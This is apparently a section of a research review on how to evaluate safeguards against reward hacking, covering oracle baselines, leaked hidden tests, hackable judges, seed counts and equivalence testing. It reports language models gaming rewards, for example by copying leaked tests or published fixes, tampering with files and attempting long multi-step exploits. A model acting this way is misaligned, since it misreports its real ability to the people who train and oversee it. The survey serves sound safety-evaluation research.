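No policy can have a higher true return than the best possible policy for the true reward. If a safeguarded agent beats the oracle, the oracle's training must have fallen short of that best policy. (On new problems, an oracle can also fall behind because it has fitted its training problems too closely.)

A comparison based on one random seed can hide a loss in performance by chance. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a proxy reward that couldn't distinguish between closely related features. With one seed, the model trained on the proxy scored 0.844 and the model trained on the true reward scored 0.838. With another seed, the scores were 0.806 and 0.905. The first seed alone could have suggested that the proxy was as good as the true reward.

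The safeguard may also give the agent extra information. In the tomato-watering game of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, the penalised agent that outscored the oracle stayed close to a reference policy that came from training on the true reward.

The update gate may have sped up learning in three gridworlds by making training gentler, an effect Opryshko and colleagues call an "implicit curriculum". Adding the gate to the oracle could test this. If the oracle then learned just as fast, the benefit would come from steadier training and not from avoiding hacks.

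A safeguard might also remove bad habits that accompany hacking. In the LeetCode experiments, models penalised by a perfect monitor solved more problems than the loophole-free baseline. The researchers wondered whether the baseline had kept some unnoticed habit similar to hacking, or whether hacking generally accompanies poor reasoning.

But this explanation doesn't fit the penalty very well. A caught hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so the penalised models received almost the same rewards as the baseline would have given for the same answers. Differences in the prompts or between runs seem at least as likely to explain the result. The significance test averaged each problem's score over three training runs and treated the problems as the sample, so it couldn't show whether three new runs would have given the same result.

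All these explanations concern a particular oracle, and a better-trained one could erase the advantage. They don't show that safeguards improve performance in general.

### Where the true reward comes in

The true reward can influence the result even when researchers say, as they often do, that they use it only for evaluation. The most direct route is a monitor that has access to the right answers. Khalifa and colleagues point out that if a detected hack loses its whole reward, the penalised reward is identical to the true reward. The method is then training on the true reward, which is oracle training.

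The true reward can also influence a method through tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, used it to pick the best penalty strength. Opryshko and colleagues could fix early versions of the update gate only because they knew what a hack looked like in each task and so noticed the hacks the gate missed.

Some settings can be chosen without that knowledge. To decide how long to train the gate's two copies, Opryshko and colleagues suggest adding an artificial transition that changes the best policy, then counting how many updates the agent needs to learn the new policy.

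Demonstrations can also supply knowledge of the task. *Right in the Right Way* describes a method that trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the model's answers from a set of demonstrations. The model's reward is the proxy reward multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. A hack that becomes common in the model's answers but is rare in the demonstrations soon loses most of its reward.

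On the Countdown-Code task, this method raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, close to the oracle's, and the hacking rate was about 1 percent. It worked even though a tenth of the demonstrations were hacks. The method didn't require checking the model's answers against the true reward during training, but it did need a supply of mostly honest solutions.

The table shows what each main method requires, including requirements that researchers met with the help of the true reward.

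| Method | What the designers must know or supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle training | The true reward for every attempt | Throughout training |
| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | Before training |
| Update gate | Experience without hacks and a way to predict behaviour (in one task, an accurate world model) | Before training |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | A trusted policy and a suitable penalty strength | Before training and in tuning |
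| Max-min training | A trusted policy and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward | Before training and in tuning |
| *MONA* | An overseer's judgement of how much each step helps with later ones | Throughout training |
| Perfect monitor | Whether each answer is a hack | Throughout training |
| Probe or AI judge | Examples or a description of hacking | Before training |
| Penalty for tampering | Which files the model must leave alone | Throughout training |
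| Cleaned data | Whether each example is correct | Once, before training |
| Discriminator | Mostly honest demonstrations | Before training |

A requirement that designers can meet once, before training, is usually much cheaper than one that applies to every attempt.

### Yardsticks that can be hacked

Few tasks have a true reward that researchers can compute exactly. In experiments on other tasks, the "true" reward is a substitute that researchers trust more than the proxy. *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests, checklists and reward models are all proxies for what people intend.

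For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues measured improvement with a larger reward model, which could also be hacked with enough training. A higher score from such a model is good evidence of improvement only if training stopped before the language model began raising its score mainly by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Hidden tests have a different weakness, since they may not stay hidden. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a language model in many environments, describes 60 environments that returned some form of the reference solution to the model. One set of software tasks listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt. In another set, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished code on the project's main branch.

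Hacks can also inflate scores during evaluation. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved published fixes or copied existing code during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an AI judge classed 24 of 500 successful attempts at Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, or 4.8 percent, as hacks. At that rate, a model that passes 60 percent of its tasks would score about 57 percent with the hacks removed. Many claimed differences between methods are no larger than this drop of about 3 points.

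Such errors matter most when they affect the two methods differently. If hidden tests leak to both models but the safeguard discourages the protected model from using them, that model will appear to have lost ability. If the evaluation misses the same hacks as the safeguard's monitor, it will count those hacks as successes.

One precaution is to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. *Right in the Right Way* used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge when training on story writing, and GPT-5.5, with different instructions, in the main evaluation. This makes it harder to mistake a trick that works on one judge for better writing, though some tricks may still work on both language models.

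Even with an exact answer key, a program can misread a model's answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text on a set of maths problems, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. A safeguard that alters how a model formats its answers could therefore appear to change its ability.

### What a few clean runs prove

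Suppose that a safeguard fails in a fraction $p$ of training runs, where failure means that the run ends in hacking. The probability that $n$ independent runs all avoid hacking is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean runs, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95 percent confidence, three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, so a safeguard that fails more often than it works could still produce them. Ten clean runs lower the limit to 26 percent, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5 percent.

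This is a serious limitation for studies of language models, since many use only three to five runs. For example, three runs without hacking under the LeetCode probe's penalty give little information about how often the penalty would fail. They are more informative if the model hacks in every run without the penalty, because they then show that the penalty has some effect, though not that it is reliable.

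Averages can hide failures too. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, about 30 percent of the runs with a standard algorithm failed, but their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the average.

The confidence interval for an average is even less suitable for this purpose, because it shows how precisely researchers know the average. It shrinks as they add runs, however much the runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting individual learning curves. That suits reward hacking well, because a run often either avoids a hack or learns it thoroughly. With only three or five runs, researchers can show them all.

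### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two methods perform equally well, though papers often cite them as support for that claim. Suppose two methods score 50 and 53, each with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2. The intervals overlap between 51 and 52, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, so the second method's advantage is statistically significant.

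Even when the interval for the difference includes zero, the experiment may have been too small to detect a loss. For example, Meek and colleagues' coding agent solved 77 percent of the original tasks at one steering setting and 75 percent without steering. Each figure came from 60 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

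An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than it. At the usual 5 percent level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

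A non-inferiority test is enough to support a claim that safety cost nothing. It rules out a performance loss larger than a chosen margin and allows any gain. In the invented example, the starting policy scores 2 and the oracle scores 6. Designers might accept losing 10 percent of that gap, which gives a margin of 0.4. The table shows three possible results.

| 90% interval for safeguarded minus oracle | Does it include zero? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
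|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to +0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| −0.2 to +0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.3 to −0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Papers tend to describe results like the top row as matching the oracle, even though the safeguard may have lost more than a fifth of the available improvement. In the bottom row, the safeguard is measurably worse than the oracle, but the loss is too small to matter by the designers' own standard.

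These tests can require many runs. If two methods are truly equal and their results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an 80 percent chance of showing non-inferiority within a margin of $\delta$ takes roughly

$$n \approx 12.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. That is about 13 runs if the standard deviation equals the margin and about 50 if it is twice the margin. The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs. With the ten runs that Opryshko and colleagues used, the margin would have to be a little more than one standard deviation.

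*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines an earlier study that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the study couldn't establish equivalence within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculated that it had only about a 3 percent chance of doing so. Even if the methods were truly equal, an 80 percent chance would have required twelve runs per method.

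Each training run counts as one observation. Testing the same few models on more problems measures those models more precisely, but it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs needed to detect a difference in reinforcement learning experiments.

Researchers in a related field rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model, a smaller version that needs fewer computing resources to run, was equivalent to the original. None of them came with a margin stated in advance.

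Singh also found that equal averages can hide changes on individual problems. In 145 comparisons, two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different problems right. A safeguarded model could match the oracle's average while losing ability on hard problems and gaining it on easy ones. Publishing the results for each problem would let readers check for this.

### Loopholes nobody planted

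In most controlled experiments, the researchers knew the loophole in advance, and often they had built it. This lets them count hacks accurately, but it also lets them design a safeguard for that specific hack. The LeetCode probe, for example, worked much better when its training examples came from the loophole it was tested on.

The tasks are also short. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that Countdown-Code covers only open manipulation within a single answer, not hacks that a model spreads over many steps or hides in its reasoning. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, some attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, which short tests cannot capture. Attempts to cheat used only 5 to 45 percent as much text as honest work on the same task. At least one agent tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, though no exploit earned any reward.

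Some findings should still carry over to unknown hacks. Whatever the hack is, a penalty has to make it less rewarding than honest failure, and a monitor that never detects a hack can't discourage it. The direction of an effect also tends to be more stable than its size. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models, software and seeds, a proxy that ignored irrelevant padding reduced the true reward, relative to the oracle, in all ten repetitions. But the size of the reduction varied, and five preplanned attempts to explain the variation were inconclusive.

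Hacking rates, penalty strengths and shares of the gap closed are therefore poor predictions for a new environment. *Right in the Right Way* does not claim that its method will always prevent hacking, despite the near-perfect result on Countdown-Code.

A better test would have one team build the loopholes and another build the safeguard without seeing them. Some loopholes should take many steps to exploit, and exploiting others should look enough like honest work to fool an ordinary monitor. The first team could then count the hacks, including those the safeguard's monitor missed.
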